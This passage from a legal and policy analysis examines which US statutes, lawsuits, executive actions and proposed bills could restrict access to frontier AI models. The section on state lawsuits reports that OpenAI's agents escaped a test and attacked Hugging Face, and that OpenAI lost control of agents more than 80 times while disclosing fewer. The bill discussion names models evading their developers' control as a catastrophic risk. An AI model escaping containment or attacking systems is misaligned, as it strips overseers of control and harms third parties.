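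But the act deals with shortages. If a factory can make only 1,000 engines a month, sending them all to the army leaves none for civilian buyers. Weights are not scarce in this way, because a developer can copy them at almost no cost. Taking a model away from Legion would not give the Pentagon any more of it. Congress also barred the President from using the power to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without first finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that the military cannot otherwise get enough without serious disruption.

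Chips might meet that test, as Mark and Scher accept, but weights would not. If officials claimed to need the servers but really wanted to keep the public from using a dangerous model, their justification would no longer hold once the company added capacity. An order for servers also would not affect someone running published weights on their own machines. Most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, so a drafter should check which powers are in force.

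### Nuclear and patent secrecy

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing plutonium and enriched uranium is secret from the moment it exists until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to classify it first. The government reads the Act as covering even a weapon design that a private person works out from public sources.

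It could therefore apply to a model's answer. If a model combined published physics into a usable bomb design, the government could argue that the developer was communicating secret data to the user, and the act lets it seek a court order to stop that. The argument is harder to apply to weights, because the government would have to show that a file of numbers contains the design on the grounds that someone can get it out with the right questions. Test results might persuade a judge, especially if the testers had needed no nuclear expertise. Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule, in *United States v. The Progressive* in 1979, and the government dropped that case before any appeal court ruled.

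Even if the argument succeeded, it would support only a narrow restriction. The developer of a hosted model could block answers about weapon design and keep the rest of the service running. A developer planning to publish weights would have to delay release until it had removed the model's ability to give those answers, which is harder than blocking them. The act doesn't cover a model's ability to write exploits or help make a pathogen. Mark and Scher treat the act as a template for a new law on dangerous AI research, and they don't think existing agencies could classify such research without a new law.

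Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention in any field of technology secret, but only after the inventor applies for a patent. Defence agencies can review the application, and if they decide that disclosure would harm national security, the patent office issues a secrecy order and withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. The inventor can seek compensation. The act also restricts filing for a patent abroad on an invention made in the United States.

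A government might use a secrecy order if an inventor tried to patent a new training method that made dangerous models much cheaper to build. But a developer can avoid this by keeping the method a trade secret. An order would also cover the invention described in the application, and publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal how the developer trained it, while selling answers through an API reveals even less. The act could occasionally prevent a technique from being published, but a government could not rely on it to restrict access to a model.

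### State lawsuits to halt models

Under state law, a plaintiff can ask a judge to stop a harmful business practice, even if no agency has licensing power. Several lawsuits against AI developers took this approach in 2026, and the orders they seek differ greatly.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the whole community shares. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. It also says OpenAI admitted losing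 control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and nuisance. It also wants penalties, repayment of money and the surrender of profits. It is not asking the court to take ChatGPT offline or ban a named model. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

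Four days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had asked the same San Francisco court for much more. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and quotes their leaders' warnings about AI as evidence. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the groups want to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. News reports called this a request to freeze frontier development, though on that account customers could keep using the models already on sale.

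Florida's case began in June as a complaint about how OpenAI marketed ChatGPT. The state originally asked for, among other things, compliance with its law on deceptive trade practices and limits on collecting children's data (EPIC, *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In September it asked for a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the order would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported in mid-November that the judge had not yet ruled and that eight other states had filed lawsuits in October.

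| Plaintiff | Who would have to obey | Main orders sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI | No new models without outside oversight; no minors on ChatGPT |
| Eight states | OpenAI | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they share human values; financial penalties |
| Public Citizen and three other nonprofits | Five developers | No development or deployment of more capable systems; no AI-run research into them |
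| California | OpenAI | An end to the alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance; $2,500 per violation from each defendant; repayment and surrender of profits |

California has the strongest case for an order. It can point to an attack that has already happened and to particular testing practices that a judge could tell OpenAI to change. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in people's homes as a public nuisance. But an order about test environments would mainly restrict OpenAI's internal use of its models and might not affect customers' access to the finished product.

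The nonprofits face more obstacles. Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. These groups claim that they diverted resources from other work to respond to the dangers of AI (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). That could be enough, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The remedy is a bigger problem, because a single state judge would have to decide which systems count as "more capable" and supervise research at five companies, mostly over harm that has not yet occurred. California courts sometimes decline unfair-competition cases that would require them to regulate a complex industry, and they would have good reason to decline this one.

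If OpenAI deceived customers by calling ChatGPT safe, the obvious remedy is to make it stop saying so, which would leave it free to keep building models. To justify halting development, Florida needs to show that the models themselves are causing unlawful harm. After Florida filed its motion, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to the pause, but nobody has shown that it did.

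### How courts read old statutes

A federal agency using one of the older statutes would have to persuade a court that Congress had given it the power. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make that harder.

The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this as allowing it to make coal plants cut output or subsidise cleaner electricity. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the major questions doctrine and held that a change so important to the energy market needed clear authorisation from Congress, which the agency lacked. Mark and Scher have no doubt that courts would apply the doctrine to a licensing scheme for AI, an industry that attracted more than $100 billion of private investment in 2024.

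Government lawyers would probably argue that a letter about one company's models is a smaller matter, but courts consider how much power an agency claims as well as how it has used that power so far. If Commerce can cut every foreigner off from two models because they are good at hacking, it can do the same to every American frontier model.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they can still give weight to an agency's view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. A new theory that hosted access is an export would be hard to defend as consistent, since BIS told cloud companies roughly the opposite in 2009 and 2014.

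The Supreme Court applied similar caution to IEEPA itself on 20 February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the statute does not authorise tariffs. The administration had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation, but Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that this does not include the power to tax. Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined him (Fed Circuit Blog, 2026). By the time of the ruling, the government had collected more than $200 billion from importers, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

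The six justices disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, and Roberts wrote that it had no exception for emergency statutes or foreign affairs, as Reason (2026) reported. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought that ordinary reading of the statute was enough. *The Regulatory Review* concludes that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. Even if it is, an agency that relies on a broad reading of an old law could still lose all six votes for different reasons.

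The tariff ruling does not affect IEEPA's main sanctions power. The statute expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions involving foreign interests, so a ban on selling model access to a named Russian company would not depend on the kind of inference the Court rejected. A fee on each foreign user's requests would look much more like the tariffs.

### Whether Congress must act

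Mark and Scher surveyed existing agencies and statutes and concluded that a licensing regime needs a new act of Congress, because they found that each one covers something else. The aviation and drug regulators can control AI in aircraft and medical devices, but not a general-purpose model before anyone has put it to such a use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes technical standards but can't enforce them. Mark and Scher think a new law would have to make clear that the agency has the authority to impose restrictions of this kind, but wouldn't have to list every restriction.

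The main counterargument is that courts defer more to the President on national security. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court read IEEPA broadly enough to let the President cancel court orders freezing Iranian assets, as part of the deal that freed American hostages. Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, where he thought Congress usually means to give the President wide discretion. He was one of the three dissenters in the tariff case. Judge Richard Taranto, who dissented in that case in a lower court, called IEEPA an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court’s Tariff Ruling*.

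This argument is strongest on questions of fact. Few judges would second-guess a finding, backed by classified tests, that a model can hack into power stations. They are less likely to defer on whether a statute covers the model. In the tariff case, they did not defer on the statute's scope, even though the President had declared emergencies and the dispute involved foreign governments.

Mark and Scher are right about a general licensing scheme, but their conclusion should not discourage a government from using existing law for narrower restrictions, such as sanctions on a named customer or a court order against a particular unsafe practice. They accept that emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Current statutes offer much less support for keeping an American model from Americans or stopping an American developer from publishing weights.

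## Restricting access by voluntary agreement and pressure

A government that lacks the power to restrict a model can still ask the developer to restrict it voluntarily. A request is quick, needs no new statute, and leaves a court little to strike down if the developer agrees. In June 2026 the Trump administration invited developers to submit models for testing before release, then used export controls against one of them. The legality of such a request depends largely on what the developer has reason to fear if it refuses.

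### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the export order against Anthropic. An earlier draft went much further, proposing a mandatory 90-day review before release, according to The Next Web, but Trump called off the signing in May because he worried that it would weaken America's lead in AI. The Miami Herald reported that OpenAI favoured vetting and that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reservations.

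The signed order applies to "covered frontier models" but does not define them. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, officials had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and decide what result would make a model covered. A developer therefore has to ask the government whether its model is covered. Because the tests measure hacking ability, they might miss a model that is dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology.

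A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and helps officials choose "trusted partners" for early access. The government must protect the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). The government's access period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait more than 30 days for the model, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

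The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. This stops officials from using that section as a licensing power, but it doesn't remove powers they have under other laws, such as export law. The June export order therefore didn't breach the disclaimer, though it was hard to reconcile with the administration's promise of a voluntary system.

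The disclaimer covers publication and distribution, so it also protects open-weight developers. An open-weight model could still qualify for voluntary review because the threshold depends on what a model can do. Early review is especially useful for these models, but the Chinese developers who publish the strongest ones have little reason to give the US government an unreleased model.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore know what the order told agencies to design, but not what happens after a worrying test result or whether a developer can contest that result.

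### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 model to everyone on 26 June. Instead it gave a small group of partners a preview and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it had done this at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

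The administration made this request before its framework was ready. By late June, officials had still not released the framework's procedures, standards or definitions, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The firm cites reports that the government wanted to evaluate security concerns while a smaller group of approved organisations used the model.

The request was a better way to limit access than the export order two weeks earlier. OpenAI could admit named partners without sorting all its users by nationality, and nobody lost a product they already relied on. The request worked because OpenAI hosted the model and agreed to cooperate.

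### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

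On 3 December the White House set deadlines for some of this work. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

None of these commitments limits who may use a model or requires a company to delay a release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". An auditor's findings could still lead a company's board to postpone a launch, or give officials a reason to ask for a delay. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the commitments might also face a claim that it deceived its customers. That claim would penalize the company for a false statement but would not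 give the government power to approve releases.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review framework is voluntary only in name. The administration decides which models need review, influences who gets early access and, in OpenAI's case, approved the public release. The June export order showed developers what they risked by refusing. The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects to doing so in secret and without clear authority from Congress, which would make favouritism easy. For example, officials could give one party's national committee, but not the other's, early access to a model before an election.

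Anthropic's experience makes refusal look even riskier. HSF Kramer reports that the company gave the government a preview of Fable 5 and worked with officials to reduce the model's risks, but still received the export order. The administration says Anthropic refused to fix a particular flaw. On either account, taking part in a review did not protect the company from a restriction.

The main reply is that no law penalises a developer for staying out of the framework. The Miami Herald wrote that the government gets a way to evaluate models but "not a formal approval gate before release". Developers also have their own reasons to delay or limit a release. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, before the order. Any company would worry about lawsuits if it ignored a warning and someone then used its model in a major attack. Commerce might also hesitate to issue another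 export order, since a developer that sued would have strong arguments.

The GPT-5.6 release looks like licensing in practice, because OpenAI wanted to launch, held back when officials asked, and launched broadly after officials agreed. But one release is thin evidence for a whole system. An informal system can also be worse for a developer than a statutory licence. A licensing agency normally has to publish its standards and explain a refusal, which the developer can then challenge in court, whereas OpenAI had no formal refusal to challenge.

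### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change its plans, but the First Amendment forbids them from using threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully suppress directly.

The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from obscene publications. The commission sent distributors lists of books and magazines it considered objectionable, asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. It also sent the lists to the police, and officers visited distributors to ask how they had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed titles and returned unsold copies.

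The commission argued that it had only given advice, since it could not ban a book or prosecute anyone. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by eight votes to one. Distributors reasonably understood the notices as threats, and the system suppressed books without a judge deciding whether they were obscene.

In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, to pursue its claim against Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator. Vullo was investigating insurance policies sold through the NRA. The NRA alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The test was whether her conduct, in context, could reasonably be understood as threatening government action to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. To decide this, courts look at the official's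 power, the words used and how the recipient reacted.

Some of the insurance policies did break state law, but that did not settle the case in Vullo's favour. A regulator can enforce the law against an insurer but can't offer it leniency in return for help in silencing someone else. Winning damages is harder than proving coercion, and in 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo was immune because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

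### A request backed by an export order

Suppose a Commerce official calls a developer and asks it to limit a new model to 20 partners for a month. The official adds that developers that refuse may get a letter like Anthropic's. That is clearly a threat, since the developer has seen two products go offline because of such a letter.

Under *Vullo*, the developer would also have to show that the official was trying to punish or suppress speech. If a court decided that releasing a model was not speech, the developer could not use these cases. If the court decided it was, the developer would compare the model to the books in *Bantam Books*, which officials kept from readers without court approval. The government would answer that it wanted to prevent hacking and had no interest in what the model expressed. That answer would be much weaker if the official had demanded that the model stop criticising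 the President.

The GPT-5.6 request is a harder case because no explicit threat is publicly known. A court could find an implied threat, since the request came two weeks after the export order. Kessler's July testimony about BIS's tools against uncooperative developers would help a developer challenging a later request more than it would help OpenAI. Even so, the apparent security motive would make a free-speech claim difficult.

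A developer could argue instead that Commerce used a threat to get something it had no legal power to order. But courts usually review only an agency's final actions, and a request normally isn't one, because the developer is legally free to refuse. An informal action can still be final. In August a federal judge treated a social media post by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as a final action because it announced a ban that took effect immediately.

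Customers would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about government pressure on social media companies because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own policies, probably caused their injuries. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 on 26 June could at least cite OpenAI's statement that it had limited access at the government's request.

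Officials who want a request to survive a legal challenge should put it in writing, give the security reason and an end date, and state that refusing carries no penalty. They can still use a lawful export power if the evidence justifies it. They shouldn't offer to overlook an unrelated violation in exchange for a delay.

### Anthropic's supply-chain cases

If a developer refuses and the government carries out its threat, the developer can claim retaliation. Anthropic made that claim against the Pentagon in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. The case shows how courts treat an AI company that refuses an official demand, although the dispute was not about limiting the public's access.

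In late 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its limits on military use. The company dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

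Anthropic refused publicly. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March.

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. She found that Anthropic was likely to prove unlawful retaliation and a denial of due process. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, a right Anthropic had never disputed.

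Lin made those findings final on 27 August. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and the Pentagon's memo attributed the risk partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon had told Anthropic that a deal was "very close" just after labelling it a danger. On due process, Lin found that the company had received no notice or chance to respond, and that no urgency justified this. The memo mistakenly warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. If asked, the company could have explained that it had no access to the models once the Pentagon deployed them.

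The ruling also covered eight other agencies that had ended their use of Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic lost in the other court, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which refused in April to suspend the second designation. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

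| Issue | San Francisco, August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | Government-wide ban, contractor boycott and designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Supply-chain risk | No basis to expect sabotage | Claude's built-in restrictions might stop it working as the military needed |
| Reason for acting | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of an essential contract term |
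| Due process | No notice or chance to respond beforehand | Prompt notice, then a fair chance to contest the decision |
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes and measures, but the judges disagreed about why the government acted. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argued in March that punishing a company for refusing to participate does not necessarily punish its speech, but that officials' attacks on Anthropic's "woke" views were evidence of an unlawful motive. Lin's explanation is more convincing for the broadest measures. A military buyer unhappy with its contract has no obvious need to stop civilian agencies from using Claude, or contractors from using it in unrelated work. The government conceded that no statute authorised the contractor boycott.

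On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It warned in its petition that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree, noting that the full court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

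These cases offer limited help to a developer that refuses to delay a release. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, a refusal is not necessarily speech, so a later export order based on documented test results would be hard to challenge as retaliation. The developer would have a much stronger claim if officials ignored the model until its chief executive criticised them, then restricted it while denouncing the company's politics. The D.C. Circuit was also reviewing the Pentagon's choice of what to buy, and the government has less freedom when it tells a company what it may sell to everyone else.

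## Writing a new law that authorises restrictions

If Congress expressly authorised restrictions on frontier models, officials would no longer need to stretch old statutes or rely on pressure. Drafters would have to decide which models the law covers, what danger justifies a restriction, who must prove that danger and how long the restriction lasts. The most detailed proposal so far is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model in an emergency, but developers would not need approval for an ordinary release.

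### Which models the law covers

The FRONTIER Act covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total, which matters because a model can gain dangerous abilities after its first training run, as GLM-5.3 did.

A developer's duties depend on its revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years.

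| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, register with Commerce and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a government-licensed organisation to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

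The Secretary could issue an emergency order against a developer in any tier.

Training computation is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It is commonly estimated by multiplying six by the number of weights a model uses for each token, then by the number of tokens in its training data. Many large open models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If one uses 50 billion weights per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than a tenth of the threshold. That model could be very good at hacking and still fall outside the law.

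Officials could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. Preventing them from lowering it is a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computation. A better law would also cover any model that scored above a set level on government tests of hacking or biology, much as Executive Order 14409 relies on hacking tests. Developers would lose some certainty about whether the law would cover a model, since they can't know its test results before they train it.

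### What justifies an emergency order

The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of these things:

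- give help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This is broader than "imminent" suggests, because "present" describes the risk rather than the harm. A model that could help someone release a pathogen next year arguably poses a present risk today. The bill also sets no minimum probability, so a Secretary could call a 1% chance of a billion-dollar attack "material".

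The definition only partly settles whether other AI models count in measuring marginal risk. It excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, so a developer couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same information. But the weapons clause covers only help that is not "publicly available", without specifying that the public source must be something other than an AI model. A developer could argue that help with writing exploits is publicly available once anyone can download a model that provides it. If courts agreed, each dangerous open-weight release would make the next one harder to restrict. A drafter should state whether other models count.

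The Secretary could limit an order to particular people, uses or ways of getting access, or let a service continue with specified safeguards. In June, for example, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block people from using Fable 5 to write exploits while still letting them use it to summarise contracts.

### Who decides, and for how long

The bill would let the Secretary first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order. That order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding based on current facts.

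If the act had been in force when Lutnick restricted Fable 5 on 12 June, the longest timetable before a renewal would have been:

| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June | Anthropic receives the provisional order |
| 10 | 22 June | Last day to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | 22 July | Last day for a decision, if Anthropic asked on day 10 |
| 45 | 27 July | The provisional order ends unless a final order replaces it |
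| 135 | 25 October | A final order issued on day 45 ends unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. But an officer chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing, and the bill doesn't define "adequate". The Secretary would also have to prepare a technical assessment before making a full finding, but only if Commerce has published relevant methods, so a Secretary could avoid this duty by never publishing any. The drafter should require Commerce to publish its methods by a fixed date.

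Only the federal district court in Washington could review an emergency order, and its decision could be appealed to the D.C. Circuit. The district court could overturn a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. A provisional order could not be reviewed until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that the emergency section itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. The real June restriction lasted 18 days, so ordinary court review would never have begun.

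Disobeying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could also face a fine of up to $1 million per violation and ten years in prison.

This is still a much better process than the one Anthropic faced. Under the bill, an order would have to describe the danger, state what would end the restriction and, where possible, explain how the developer could fix the problem. Congress would receive a copy within three days. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed, and would have 14 days to decide a developer's request to lift it. The main weakness is that the same political appointee would start the case and decide it, with no judge involved for up to six weeks.

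Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers clear rules. His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin defends it as aimed only at the few companies developing the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Most of the criticism has come from people who want the bill to go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that an earlier draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The emergency power already covers internal use, so the Secretary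 could restrict agents like OpenAI's once they looked dangerous, but containment rules could require precautions before that point.

### The exclusivity clause

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would be the only power that any federal official, including the President, could use to limit a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used another power for that purpose, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

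The clause would have given Anthropic a strong argument in June if the government's reason was the one Sacks gave, that a bypass had unlocked something like a cyber weapon. It would help less if the government gave a different reason. Commerce could cite a fear of diversion to foreign military intelligence, for example, and the developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

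The exclusivity clause also leaves a gap for less serious dangers. If Commerce thought a model might cause $200 million in damage, it couldn't use the emergency power, but the clause wouldn't apply either. Commerce could still try to restrict the model with an export letter, which would give the developer fewer safeguards than in a more serious case. Congress could fix this by applying the clause to every restriction on a model for safety reasons and listing exceptions, such as sanctions on named foreign buyers.

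### What an order could do about published weights

The bill has no separate regime for open weights. It counts making a model available for copying as deployment, so the Secretary could order a developer not to publish a model's weights. Releasing the weights of a model that the developer already hosts can also count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new public report on the model and its risks. But the developer may publish that report with the weights, which could leave officials no time to act. Requiring 30 days' notice would help much more.

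An order issued after publication would bind the developer, its affiliates and its successors, as well as anyone who knows about the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. Courts use similar wording in injunctions, and they generally don't apply it to people who act independently. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but only when someone bound by the order develops, deploys or uses them.

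| Where the model is | Could the order stop its use or distribution? |
|---|---|
| The developer's own service and download page | Yes |
| The developer's official page on Hugging Face | Probably, once Hugging Face knows about the order |
| A cloud company hosting the model under a contract with the developer | Probably, once the company knows about the order |
| A cloud company that downloaded the weights independently | Probably not |
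| A company running or fine-tuning its own copy | Probably not |
| A mirror site abroad | Not in practice |

The bill could also cover foreign developers that do business with Americans. But if Moonshot ignored an order, an American court would struggle to enforce it in Beijing. To stop Americans from running a published model, Congress would have to authorise orders against hosts and users, ideally starting with large cloud companies.

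### Anthropic's proposal to put a judge first

Anthropic says it has promoted its Advanced AI Framework to federal and state lawmakers since June. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft, said it represented the framework's proposals and called them "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

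The draft uses the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. A risk involving only chemical or nuclear weapons would not qualify, though it could under the FRONTIER Act.

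The larger difference is that a judge in Washington would have to agree before the government could halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). Independent evaluators would test developers and their models, and have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department. They would have to register with the department but would not need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

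The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour rule, but Commerce would license the organisations that assess very large developers and could revoke the licence of any that failed to do its job. This matters because an evaluator whose only risk is losing its client has a reason to be lenient.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft puts the company's business interests first and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second claim is too strong as a description of the law, because the government's current powers over an American model are so doubtful. It is fairer in practice, since Commerce took two models offline in June without asking a judge, and a new law that ruled this out would slow officials down.

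Anthropic has an interest in making its own products harder to shut down, but requiring a judge's approval is still a reasonable safeguard, and easier to defend than the draft's narrow list of dangers. A judge can test the evidence before customers lose the service and, in an emergency, can issue a temporary order within a day.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would revise part of the draft bill after safety advocates protested. The company accepted that the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

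### The AI Kill Switch Act

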